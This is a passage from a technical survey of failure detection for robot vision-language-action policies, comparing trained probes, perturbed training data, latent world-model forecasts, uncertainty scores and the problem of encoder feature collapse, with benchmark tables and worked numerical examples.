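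VLA-TuG is an LSTM with 256 hidden units that takes backbone embeddings as input. It outputs a failure score and the type of failure, and a third output matches the LSTM's internal state to a short text description of what the robot is doing. Removing the second and third outputs made no consistent difference to failure detection. The simulated data consists of 3,180 rollouts, with 500 each from π₀.₅ and GR00T-N1.7 on LIBERO-10 and another 2,180 from GR00T on LIBERO-X. Both policies rarely failed on the original LIBERO-10 tasks, so half of the LIBERO-10 rollouts use a version in which objects block part of the camera's view.

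The next table gives the early-detection score on unseen tasks for each labelling scheme. This is the same measure used earlier for distance scores, where perfect detection scores 100 and guessing scores about 20.

| Scheme | LIBERO-10, π₀.₅ | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new tasks | LIBERO-X, new combinations | LIBERO-X, new skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
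| Onset window | 45.4 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Onset window and aftermath | 50.2 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| Whole rollout | 52.0 | 43.8 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |

"New combinations" holds out combinations of skill, object and location whose parts occur elsewhere in the training data, while "new skill" holds out a whole type of behaviour. Pre-onset labels score far higher than whole-rollout labels in both cases. On LIBERO-10 with π₀.₅, whole-rollout labels score slightly higher, but the results varied by 11 to 21 points between data splits, so neither scheme is clearly better in that column.

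The benchmarks may differ because rollouts can continue for longer after a failure on LIBERO-X. Based on the published averages for each failure type, the typical failure occurs about 12 seconds into a LIBERO-X rollout, which can last 60 seconds. For π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10, it occurs about 11 seconds into a rollout of up to 26 seconds. If failed rollouts usually run to the time limit, about four fifths of the steps that the whole-rollout scheme labels as failures on LIBERO-X come after the failure itself, compared with just over half on LIBERO-10. This would make the choice of labels matter more on LIBERO-X.

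### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The early-detection scores below compare VLA-TuG, using pre-onset labels, with detectors that Podolinsky and colleagues reimplemented on the same embeddings. They held out one of eight tasks at a time on the real robot, a Kinova arm running GR00T.

| Detector | LIBERO-10, π₀.₅, seen | LIBERO-10, π₀.₅, unseen | LIBERO-X, seen skills | LIBERO-X, new skill | Real robot, unseen |
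|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 75.1 | 47.9 | 67.8 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| LSTM, whole-rollout labels | 75.5 | 34.9 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 85.7 | 40.2 | 71.2 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.1 | 24.2 | 68.5 | 19.0 | 8.3 |

Mahalanobis distance predicts failure better than either probe on tasks from the training data, but it is no better than the probes on unseen tasks. It does worse than chance when an entire skill is absent from the training data.

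The distance score's good performance on seen tasks is less surprising because it also used failed rollouts. Subtracting the distance to past failures from the distance to past successes turns the score into a classifier. Suppose an embedding has one entry, and successes centre on 0 and failures on 4, both with a variance of 1. With squared distances, the score is x² − (x − 4)² = 8x − 16, which is negative below 2 and positive above it. A simple linear classifier would draw the same boundary. When the two groups have different covariances, the boundary curves.

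The same calculation shows how a new task can make the score unreliable. Suppose a second entry depends mainly on the task. In the training data its mean is 0 for both outcomes, but its variance is 1 among successes and 2 among failures. If a new task moves this entry to 10, the score rises by 100/1 − 100/2 = 50 at every step, whether or not the robot is failing. If the variances were swapped, the score would fall by 50 and the detector would probably miss every failure. A trained probe can learn to ignore an entry that doesn't help separate outcomes, but it isn't guaranteed to.

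VLA-TuG's lead over the LSTM with whole-rollout labels isn't only due to the labels. VLA-TuG also uses a constant threshold, while the LSTM uses a time-varying band. Training settings matter too, since VLA-TuG trained with whole-rollout labels scored 21.6 on new skills, well below the other LSTM's 30.1. Comparing labelling schemes within VLA-TuG therefore gives better evidence about the labels than comparing the two detectors.

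VLA-TuG's probe did not score highest in every test. On LIBERO-10 with GR00T, it scored 47.4 on unseen tasks, while the LSTM trained with whole-rollout labels scored 51.2. On individual new tasks from LIBERO-X, the MLP from *SAFE* scored slightly higher, with 42.3 against 40.2. The real-robot result is the most discouraging, since 25.8 is barely above guessing.

The results also depend on the failure times, which an AI model annotated from video. Podolinsky and colleagues tested this by moving every failure time one or two seconds later. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG kept its rank among the detectors, but on the real robot, the LSTM with whole-rollout labels overtook it. The exact moment of failure is often debatable. For instance, when the robot kept missing a grasp, *SAFE*'s human annotators marked the failure only after a few attempts.

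For the alarm, Podolinsky and colleagues use their two-sided guarantee on false alarms and early detections, at 90% confidence. Both limits held in every certified run on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of certified runs and the detection limit in 57 to 90%, depending on the targets.

Labelled failures can also be used to predict the type of failure, so that a robot can retry a bad grasp but call a person if it is reaching for the wrong object. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, VLA-TuG identified the correct type at its first alarm 20 to 26% of the time, with each type weighted equally, compared with 14% for random guessing. On unseen real tasks, it was correct 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The correct type was among its top three predictions 56 to 60% of the time on LIBERO-X, against 43% for guessing. This may be accurate enough for choosing a cautious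 response, but hardly for choosing a specific repair.

### Finding the telling steps from outcomes alone

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to do without annotated failure times, which take extra work to produce. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, borrows from multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole bag of examples, here a rollout, and the learner has to find the examples responsible for it. The probe is again an LSTM, but it takes its features from the part of the VLA that produces actions.

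Training compares a failed rollout with a successful one and looks only at their highest scores:

L_inter = max(0, m − max sₜ(failed) + max sₜ(successful))

With a margin m of 1, peak scores of 0.7 in the failed rollout and 0.4 in the successful one give a loss of 0.7. Training reduces the loss by raising the failed rollout's peak and lowering the successful one's, without assuming when either peak occurs. AUROC computed from peak scores measures how often the failed rollout scores higher in such pairs, so this loss trains the probe almost directly for AUROC.

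The loss affects only one step per rollout at a time, so Park and colleagues add another that shapes the score over time. It takes the largest jump in the score as the estimated start of the failure, then requires the average score from that point on to exceed the average before it by a margin m′:

L_intra = max(0, m′ − average after + average before)

For scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the largest jump is at the fourth step. The scores average 0.13 before that step and 0.85 from that step on, so the gap of 0.72 exceeds a margin of 0.5 and the shaping loss is 0. The largest jump is arbitrary at the start of training, so the probe first trains for 50 passes only on the comparison between rollouts. Training on that comparison alone gave a balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 of 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.86 for π₀. The shaping loss alone gave about 0.6 for both, and the two together gave 0.84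 and 0.89.

The next table gives the balanced accuracy on unseen tasks. VLABench is another set of simulated tasks, and the real-world tests used an xArm 6 robot with cubes and kitchen objects. The MLP is the one from *SAFE*.

| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek | MLP, whole-rollout labels | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
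| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| π₀.₅, VLABench | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| π₀.₅, real cubes | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| π₀.₅, real kitchen | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Hide-and-Seek comes first in every row, but on VLABench its lead over nearest neighbours is only one point, well within the variation between runs.

Park and colleagues also trained their own probe with the outcome label on every step, and found it 19 percentage points worse on both LIBERO-10 policies. That difference probably overstates how much such labels hurt performance. The drop puts this version of the probe at about 0.65 for OpenVLA and 0.70 for π₀, while the MLP from *SAFE*, which also uses the outcome label for every step, averages 0.80 and 0.84 over seen and unseen tasks.

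Hide-and-Seek and VLA-TuG address different problems, so their approaches to the steps before a failure need not conflict. Hide-and-Seek treats those steps as normal and a failure label on them as noise. Park and colleagues count an alarm at any point in a failed rollout as a success, so recognising a failure that has already happened is enough. Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms at or before the failure, so their probe has to find signs in steps that look almost normal. Podolinsky and colleagues did not test Hide-and-Seek on that measure.

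In the failures Hide-and-Seek caught on LIBERO-10, its alarms came on average 2 to 8% of the rollout's length before the annotated failure, or half a second to two seconds in a 25-second attempt. On unseen OpenVLA tasks, the MLP's alarms came 27% of the rollout's length after the failure. Park and colleagues attribute this delay to the MLP's running total, which tends to make alarms late. Even with an average lead of 2%, many of Hide-and-Seek's alarms could have come after the failure, and Park and colleagues don't report how many came in time.

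On average, the score also jumps close to the annotated time of failure. For OpenVLA, the jump comes 42% of the way through the rollout and the failure at 40%; for π₀, the figures are 47% and 48%. These averages could match even if the two times differed within individual rollouts. Training with the annotated times instead of the estimated ones made hardly any difference for OpenVLA and raised balanced accuracy on unseen tasks for π₀ only from 0.89 to 0.92, which is better evidence that the estimates are close.

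Park and colleagues found that successes and failures overlapped in a t-SNE plot when every step of a failed rollout was labelled a failure. Relabelling the steps before the failure as successes separated the groups much more clearly. This supports their view of the labels, but it also suggests that prediction is hard because the VLA's internal features in the moments before a failure mostly resemble those from successful rollouts.

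A separate experiment suggests that the failure score carries information about the actions themselves. At each decision in LIBERO-10, π₀ generated several action chunks and the robot executed the one with the lowest score. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. All the candidates came from the same moment, so a probe that detected only task difficulty or elapsed time could not have distinguished between them. The gain is modest, and Park and colleagues give no measure of its uncertainty.

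### Training on deliberately perturbed scenes

A probe trained only on rollouts from tidy scenes may react to clutter or unusual wording, whatever labels it uses. To vary the training data in *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) place extra objects in simulated scenes or rephrase the instruction without changing the task, then run the policy again and record whether it succeeds. On a real Franka arm, they also change the background and the arrangement of the objects. They discard new rollouts whose hand movements are nearly the same as those already in the training set.

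The perturbed rollouts can help in training by giving the probe examples of cluttered scenes in which the robot still succeeds. They can also correct the threshold during calibration. If the scores of successful rollouts peak at 0.5 in tidy scenes and at 0.6 in cluttered ones, a threshold of 0.55 calibrated only on tidy scenes would flag every success in a cluttered scene. Including cluttered scenes raises the threshold, but the probe then misses failures whose scores peak between the old threshold and the new one.

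The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine calibration targets. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught. The simulated tests use LIBERO-Plus, which includes its own changes to scenes and instructions.

| Detector | π₀, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π₀, real | π₀-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed data only | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
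| Perturbed training | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Perturbed calibration | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predicting failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement comes from training. Yet for π₀ on the real robot, every version of the probe has a lower F1 than an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm is useless in practice, but its F1 is high when failures are common. If a share p of rollouts fail, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), so its score of 0.73 corresponds to a failure rate of about 58%. In this test, the probes mainly erred by missing failures. At a false-alarm target of 10%, the probe trained on unperturbed data had an F1 of 0.17, and training on perturbed data raised it to 0.45.

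Rajaprakash and colleagues also report larger gains in a measure they call ROC-AUC, such as a rise from 0.26 to 0.38 for π₀ on the real robot. Unlike the ordinary AUROC, it covers only the false-alarm rates that their thresholds reach, so an alarm that always sounds gets 0 instead of 0.5. Perturbed calibration alone raised it from 0.33 to 0.44 for π₀ in simulation, although the probe and its scores were the same. An AUROC computed from peak scores would not have changed. F1 is therefore the safer measure here.

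Some of the gain may come from having more failures in the training set. For π₀ in simulation, the unperturbed training set had 436 successes and only 16 failures, and the perturbed rollouts added 15 failures. A fair test of the perturbations would compare them with adding the same number of failures from ordinary scenes.

Rajaprakash and colleagues' probe generally did worse when they pooled a larger set of changes, including lighting and table textures, than when they used only extra objects and rephrased instructions. Training in simulation helped on the real robot, where a probe trained on simulated rollouts and calibrated on real perturbed ones had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on the smaller real dataset.

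### What labelled failures cost and cover

The embedding-based baselines in these studies also used labelled failures. *SAFE* trained random network distillation and logpZO once on successes and once on failures, and used the difference. Park and colleagues also used failures in their distance and density scores. The comparisons therefore show that a trained probe usually makes better use of failures on new tasks, but they do not measure how much it gains over a detector that uses only successes.

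As policies improve, they produce fewer failures for training a classifier. *SAFE* dropped a task of picking up a can because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. An engineer can make a task harder, as Podolinsky and colleagues did by blocking the camera's view, but the resulting failures may differ from those in ordinary use.

Coverage is just as much of a problem, because the mix of failures varies a lot between settings, even for the same family of policy. In Podolinsky and colleagues' data for GR00T, failed grasps made up 9% of failures on LIBERO-X but 57% on the real robot, while acting on the wrong object fell from 37% to 1%. A probe trained on the simulated failures would therefore have relatively few examples of the most common failure on the real robot.

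Small real datasets also limit calibration. With eight real tasks and 399 rollouts, each data split left only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for setting the threshold. These were too few for Podolinsky and colleagues to certify limits on both false alarms and missed failures in at least half of the runs, so they reported those guarantees only for LIBERO-X.

A probe is also specific to one version of the policy. *SAFE* trained separate probes for two versions of the same VLA, made for different robots, because their internal features were not comparable. Fitting VLA-TuG takes only 6.8 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so most of the work after a policy update is running the new policy until it has failed often enough to train a new probe.

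## Forecasting failure with learned models of how embeddings change

Most of the scores so far evaluate an observation the robot already has. A gripper beside a mug can look normal even if the next action will knock the mug over. To raise an alarm in time, a detector needs a forecast of what that action will do. A latent world model provides this forecast by predicting how the embedding will change when the robot acts.

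### The encoder and the transition model

An encoder e turns the observation oₜ into an embedding zₜ. A transition model f then predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action:

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

To predict further ahead, the software feeds the prediction back into the model with the next action, so ẑₜ₊₂ = f(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁). It uses no new images after the first step.

Training uses recorded rollouts, where the next observation is known. If the encoder trains at the same time, it isn't enough to penalise the gap between prediction and outcome. The encoder could map every image to the same vector, which would make the prediction perfect and useless. A common remedy is to add the reconstruction error of an autoencoder with decoder d:

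L = ‖d(zₜ₊₁) − oₜ₊₁‖² + β · ‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train a probabilistic version of this. Their encoder and transition model both output distributions, and the second term measures how much the two differ. Other systems can't use this shortcut because they start from a frozen, pretrained image encoder.

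### How errors grow over a horizon

Suppose one entry of an embedding follows zₜ₊₁ = 1.2zₜ + aₜ, but the model predicts 1.2zₜ + aₜ + 0.1. The entry starts at 0 and the robot does nothing (aₜ = 0), so the true value stays at 0. Each forecast step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds another 0.1. The forecast is 0.10 after one step, 0.22 after two, 0.99 after six, 1.29 after seven and 2.60 after ten. A classifier that counts values above 1 as failures will therefore raise a false alarm at the seventh step.

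How fast the error grows depends on the task. With a factor of 1 instead of 1.2, the error after ten steps is 1.0, and with 0.8 it never exceeds 0.5. A stack of blocks about to tip is like the 1.2 case, because small differences get larger, and a peg sliding into a funnel is like the 0.8 case.

Training on longer forecasts can help. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) start with one-step predictions and double the horizon every 16 passes over the data, up to 32 steps. Errors can also build up during execution if the policy itself contains a world model, because execution errors enter the history from which the policy makes its later predictions (*Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models*, 2026).

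### Scoring simulated futures

The most direct use of a world model is to simulate several futures and apply an ordinary failure score to them:

```
z ← embedding of the current observation
repeat N times:
    y ← z
    repeat L times:
        a ← the policy's action for y
        y ← a sample from the transition model, given y and a
        record the failure score of y
score ← average of the recorded scores
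```

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) built a monitor that forecasts failure by simulating future embeddings with a world model, described in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*. Their policy takes as input the same embeddings that the world model predicts, so it can choose actions in a simulated future without images. The world model's transition model has a random input, so repeated simulations differ. The monitor simulates 200 futures of ten steps each and requests human help if their average nearest-neighbour distance from the demonstrations is too large. Otherwise, a classifier scores the futures, and the monitor requests help once five of the last ten states look like failures.

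The classifier can be trained without any completed failures. A person supervises the first round of deployment and takes over whenever the robot seems likely to fail, and the states just before each takeover become the failure examples. The takeovers form a separate class because they often happen in similar states. These labels reflect one person's judgement of risk, and nobody knows how many of the interrupted attempts would have succeeded.

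By the third round, the robot and its human helper together succeeded in 100% and 98.7% of attempts on two simulated tasks, and in 92.5% and 82.9% on two real ones. With the best competing monitor, the rates were 88.1%, 80.0%, 57.5% and 70.0%. Team success depends on the helper as well as the monitor, so Liu and colleagues also checked how well the monitor's alarms matched the times when a supervising person took over. The number of steps flagged by both, divided by the number flagged by either, was 0.21 to 0.32, against at most 0.20 for the other monitors. If two flagged stretches are equally long, a value of 0.25 means they share 40% of their steps. The monitor's alarms therefore often differed from the person's judgment of when help was needed.

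*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor system, Sirius-Fleet, which shares one frozen world model among many tasks. Each task has its own failure classifier and distance score, which uses the PCA with k-means method that FAIL-Detect later adapted. The transition model takes the last ten embeddings as input but not the proposed action, so it predicts what usually follows such a history, whichever action the policy proposes.

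Its distance threshold changes as the policy improves, so that tasks the robot does well trigger fewer requests for help. The threshold is a percentile of the distances in past data, given by

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 · e^(−3.2p)

The paper defines p as the share of human intervention, but the formula has the intended effect only if p is the share of time the robot works alone. With that second definition, the threshold rises from about the 78th percentile for a robot under constant human control to about the 94th for a fully autonomous one.

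With this monitor, the robots and their helpers succeeded in more than 95% of attempts, both on 12 simulated groups of tasks and on ten real tasks. The shared world model had a lower prediction error than models trained on single tasks, for example 0.00012 compared with 0.00032 for turning on a tap. But each model learns its own encoder, so the errors may not be on the same scale.

### ReAP: scoring the proposed action

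Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), a different group, make the forecast in *ReAP* depend on the action chunk the policy is about to execute. They first train a detector on successful and failed rollouts. It compresses features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, into 256 numbers and turns these into a risk between 0 and 1. The training target for this risk is 0 throughout a successful rollout and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one.

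ReAP then freezes the detector and trains a transition model to predict the detector's 256 numbers several steps ahead, given the current view and the proposed actions. The detector scores this prediction to give a forecast risk. Because the transition model predicts the final step directly, its errors don't compound as they do in a step-by-step simulation. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current risk or the forecast risk crosses its own threshold. If each threshold has a false-alarm limit of 5%, the limit for the pair is 10%.

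The table gives time-weighted accuracy, averaged over five calibration targets. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and Fast-WAM is a policy derived from a world model.

| Policy and test | Current view | Forecast | Either | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.622 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| π₀.₅, RoboTwin | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
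| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.578 |

The other detectors included logpZO, random network distillation and both probes from *SAFE*. ReAP has the highest time-weighted accuracy in every row. On balanced accuracy, which doesn't account for how early an alarm comes, it ranks first only for Fast-WAM. Much of its advantage therefore comes from earlier alarms. For the failures it caught on LIBERO-10, its alarms preceded the failure by an average of 8% of the rollout's length for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π₀. An AI model estimated the failure times from video.

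The forecast adds only 0.005 to 0.014 to the score for the current view, which is within the variation between training runs. The combined alarm does better, but it has two chances to go off. A fair test would compare it with a single score whose threshold allows the same number of false alarms.

On 75 failed and 75 successful OpenVLA rollouts, the forecast caught 58 failures with 13 false alarms, and the current view caught 45 with 14. Together they caught 62 with 21 false alarms, which is four more failures and eight more false alarms than the forecast alone. For π₀, the current view did better than the forecast, catching 47 of 60 failures against 42, with two false alarms each. These counts all come from one run.

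Liu and colleagues tested whether the forecast depends on the actions. Time-weighted accuracy for OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when they swapped in actions from another rollout of the same task, and to 0.520 when they retrained the transition model without actions. The second result probably overstates the value of the actions, because the detector for the current view doesn't use them either and reaches 0.671. Some of the drop must come from how the retrained model learned.

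Forecasting more steps ahead did not help much. For π₀, forecasts of 1, 5 and 10 steps scored 0.745, 0.744 and 0.755, and forecasts of 20 and 30 steps both scored 0.736. For OpenVLA, which proposes one action at a time, the forecast covers a single step. Transfer to new tasks was also weak. On three held-out tasks, ReAP scored 0.568 and the LSTM from *SAFE* scored 0.556, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

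On a real two-armed robot, ReAP scored highest on the plate-stacking and cube-picking tasks, but the MLP from *SAFE* beat it on cloth folding, 0.624 to 0.603. ReAP's forecast adds about 14 milliseconds to a 67-millisecond policy call. *ContactGuard* (2026) saves computation by forecasting only when a grasp is imminent, and scores the one action chunk that would bring the gripper into contact with the object.

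### Comparing the forecast with what happens

A world model can also raise an alarm when the robot's surroundings don't respond to its actions as they normally do:

```
keep the recent embeddings and the actions the robot is about to execute
wait until the robot has executed them
z ← embedding of the new observation
score ← mismatch between z and the forecast
```

This approach needs no failure classifier, so the world model can train on successes alone. Huang, Cai and colleagues use it for surgical robots in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their detector, FoMo-FD, uses four past embeddings and four commanded actions to model the distribution of the embedding after those actions. Each embedding has 2,048 numbers, compressed from DINOv2 features. A fixed camera and a wrist camera have separate scores and thresholds.

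Two of the four tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, are simulated. The other two, pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt, are done on a real da Vinci research robot with synthetic tissue. The test set has 80 successful rollouts and 320 failed ones, covering 20 kinds of failure. The policy failed on its own in 90 of the failed rollouts. Huang and colleagues caused the other 230 failures, for example by opening the gripper, making the needle slip, altering the robot's response to commands, covering the view with simulated blood or freezing the camera image. Each task has its own conformal threshold, set from 19 successful rollouts outside the test set with a false-alarm target of 5%.

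With the wrist camera, the detector caught 95.6% of failures and wrongly flagged 2.5% of successes. The averages over four training runs were 93.4% and 4.7%. It caught 98.7% of the staged failures but only 87.8% of those the policy produced on its own, which better indicate how it would perform in ordinary use. With the fixed camera, it caught only 46.2% of failures, probably because most of the evidence of failure is at the tip of the instrument.

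The forward method measures the mismatch by generating one predicted embedding and computing its distance from the real one. FoMo-FD instead runs the flow backwards from the real embedding and scores the resulting noise vector as logpZO does. The table compares scores from the wrist camera. All but the last two come from flow-matching world models, and the first, third and fourth use the same model.

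| Score | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backward to noise | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Backward, trained without actions | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Forward prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Spread of sampled forecasts | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 2.5% |

Huang and colleagues explain that forward error penalises normal variation. Suppose that, after the same history and actions, one entry of the embedding normally varies with a standard deviation of 3 because soft tissue wobbles. Another entry, for the needle's position in the gripper, has a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared forward error of a normal outcome averages about 9, and a needle displaced by 1 adds only 1. An exact backward flow divides each deviation by that entry's standard deviation before squaring, so a normal outcome averages 2 and the displaced needle adds 100.

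Even with thresholds chosen afterwards to allow 5% false alarms on each task, forward error caught only 29% of failures, so the choice of threshold didn't cause the gap. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't report a direct test, which would divide the forward error in each direction by the spread of the sampled forecasts.

Conditioning on the past helps detect failures in which each image looks normal. When the gripper drifted sideways while grasping the ring, FoMo-FD's wrist score caught all 20 failures, while logpZO caught none. When the camera froze, FoMo-FD caught nine of ten and logpZO caught one. But an abnormal history can make an abnormal present look consistent. With objects in unusual starting positions in the needle task, FoMo-FD's fixed-camera score caught three of 20 failures, while logpZO caught 19. Counting an alarm from either score raised fixed-camera detection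 to 64.1% without any false alarms.

A mismatch score can't be computed until the next observation arrives. On the real robot, the four actions take about 0.4 seconds. The study counts only alarms at or after the start of a failure, and for the wrist camera these alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. Such an alarm comes too late to prevent a needle from being dropped, but it can limit the damage.

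### Using the model's own uncertainty

Like the forecast in ReAP, an uncertainty score is available before the robot acts, but it measures how far the forecast can be trusted. Seo and colleagues need such a score for UNISafe, which overrides dangerous actions. They tested a world model without the score in a simulation of a car that must avoid a forbidden area. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one such area. When the world model simulated the car driving in, the forecast jumped to a safe position elsewhere, so no classifier or distance score would flag the predicted embedding.

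UNISafe therefore scores the step from one embedding to the next. It trains five or ten separate predictors on the same data, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next embedding:

```
z ← current embedding
a ← proposed action
for each predictor k:
    pₖ ← predicted distribution of the next embedding, given z and a
score ← entropy of the average of all pₖ − average entropy of the pₖ
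```

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the average entropy removes randomness on which the predictors agree, such as the wobble of soft tissue, and leaves their disagreement, which should be large where training data is scarce. For two predictors with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by δ, the version of entropy used in UNISafe gives

score = log 2 − log(1 + e^(−δ²/4σ²))

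If both models predict a mean of 5, the score is 0 for any σ. If they predict 4 and 6, the score is 0.05 for σ = 3 but 0.69 for σ = 0.1. The variance of the two means, a more common measure of disagreement, is 1 for either σ.

UNISafe sets the threshold by applying conformal prediction to ordinary rollouts. It treats any step above the threshold as a failure, along with the failures that a classifier has learned to detect from labelled examples. It then uses simulated futures to learn which states still allow the robot to avoid failure, and replaces the proposed action when the next state would not.

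In the car simulation, the entropy score identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A density model of the predicted embedding alone identified 56% of unsafe states, as one would expect if forecasts tend to drift back to familiar embeddings. Adding the action to the density model raised that share to 87%. The variance of the predicted means had a balanced accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the entropy score.

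The difference was larger when a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, 41% of 1,000 attempts failed. A filter that ignored uncertainty reduced this to 30%. UNISafe reduced it to 20% but left another 8% unfinished. Measuring uncertainty by the variance instead reduced failures to 18% but left 28% unfinished, because the filter intervened too often in response to normal randomness.

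Several predictors trained on the same data can still make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues also note that their predictors are separate from the world model, so disagreement among the predictors may not reflect the world model's errors.

Ward and colleagues used a single network to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the next embedding, and took the average standard deviation as the score. They tested the score on a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables under remote human control. The score classified 92.0% of rollouts correctly, compared with 87.9% for the same model's prediction error and 89.3% for logpZO.

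This is the opposite of the surgical result, where the spread of forecasts was almost useless. But Huang and colleagues measured the spread of 16 samples from a flow, while this network outputs its standard deviations directly. The cable test also has only seven successful and nine failed rollouts, so the gap between uncertainty and prediction error amounts to less than one rollout.

In one failed rollout, the uncertainty score rose quickly before the robot dropped the cable. It also rose during harmless grasp attempts, which were rare in the training data. The score returned to normal once the cable had fallen out of view.

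## What the encoder discards: feature collapse and distance awareness

Nearly every score described so far, including the forecast of a world model, starts from an embedding. If the encoder e turns two observations x and x′ into the same vector, any score s computed from that vector is the same for both:

e(x) = e(x′) implies s(e(x)) = s(e(x′))

If the encoder maps two observations to the same embedding, no distance, density or trained probe computed from that embedding can tell them apart, and collecting more rollouts for the detector doesn't help. The detector would need another input, such as the raw image or a different encoder's features. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name feature collapse for when an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones.

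Near-collapse is less serious, because Mahalanobis distance can still pick up a tiny difference if successful embeddings vary even less in that direction.

### A mug of a new colour

Suppose an observation consists of a mug's position p and its colour c, and the encoder keeps only the position, so e(p, c) = p. All the demonstrations use red mugs. A blue mug in one of the demonstrated positions then has an embedding distance of zero from the demonstrations.

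If colour has no effect on the task, an engineer would want the encoder to discard it. Suppose the robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts with blue mugs. A detector that responds to the new colour would flag all 100 attempts, including the 90 successes. A detector that uses only position would raise none of these false alarms.

Suppose the blue mugs also have a slippery glaze, and 70 of the 100 attempts fail. The position-only detector can't warn of these failures before the grasp, because it has no colour information. It may still detect a failure as it happens, because a mug that slips out of the gripper changes position.

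Feature collapse also affects the policy. In a small policy, the decoder receives only the embedding, so two observations with the same embedding lead to the same distribution of actions. If the encoder discards a new colour, for example, that colour can't change the actions. The failures that collapse hides are therefore those in which the usual actions no longer work, as with the slippery mug. This argument is weaker for a VLA, where the detector often uses a single layer or an average of many vectors and can miss a detail that still influences the actions.

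Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a similar example, in which the correct label depends on only one of two inputs. The other input is usually close to 0, but one day it is 1,000. An alarm seems right if that input is a medical measurement, but the model should ignore the value if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data alone isn't enough to determine which response is correct.

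### The two-sided Lipschitz condition

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data. A score computed from embeddings can only have this property if distances between embeddings reflect meaningful distances between inputs. The usual formal requirement is a two-sided Lipschitz condition, also called bi-Lipschitz:

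L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

The inequality must hold for every pair of inputs, with fixed constants 0 < L₁ < L₂. The left side makes the encoder sensitive by requiring different inputs to have different embeddings, which rules out collapse. The right side makes it smooth, so a little camera noise can't move the embedding far and trigger a false alarm. Smoothness alone is not enough, because an encoder that maps every image to the same vector is also smooth.

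If red is c = 0 and blue is c = 5, a red mug and a blue mug in the same position are 5 apart as inputs but 0 apart after the position-only encoder, so no positive L₁ satisfies the condition. An encoder that outputs (p, 0.1c) satisfies it with L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 1, and places the two mugs 0.5 apart.

The condition is only as useful as the distance between inputs that it preserves. A slight camera movement changes far more pixels than a missing screw does. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually favour semantically meaningful distances. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Postels, Segu and colleagues are more sceptical because they consider Euclidean distance, which the standard methods rely on, meaningless for images.

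### DUQ: penalising the gradient

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' image classifier, DUQ, learns a centre m_c for each class c and measures how close an input is to it:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c e(x) − m_c‖² / (2nσ²))

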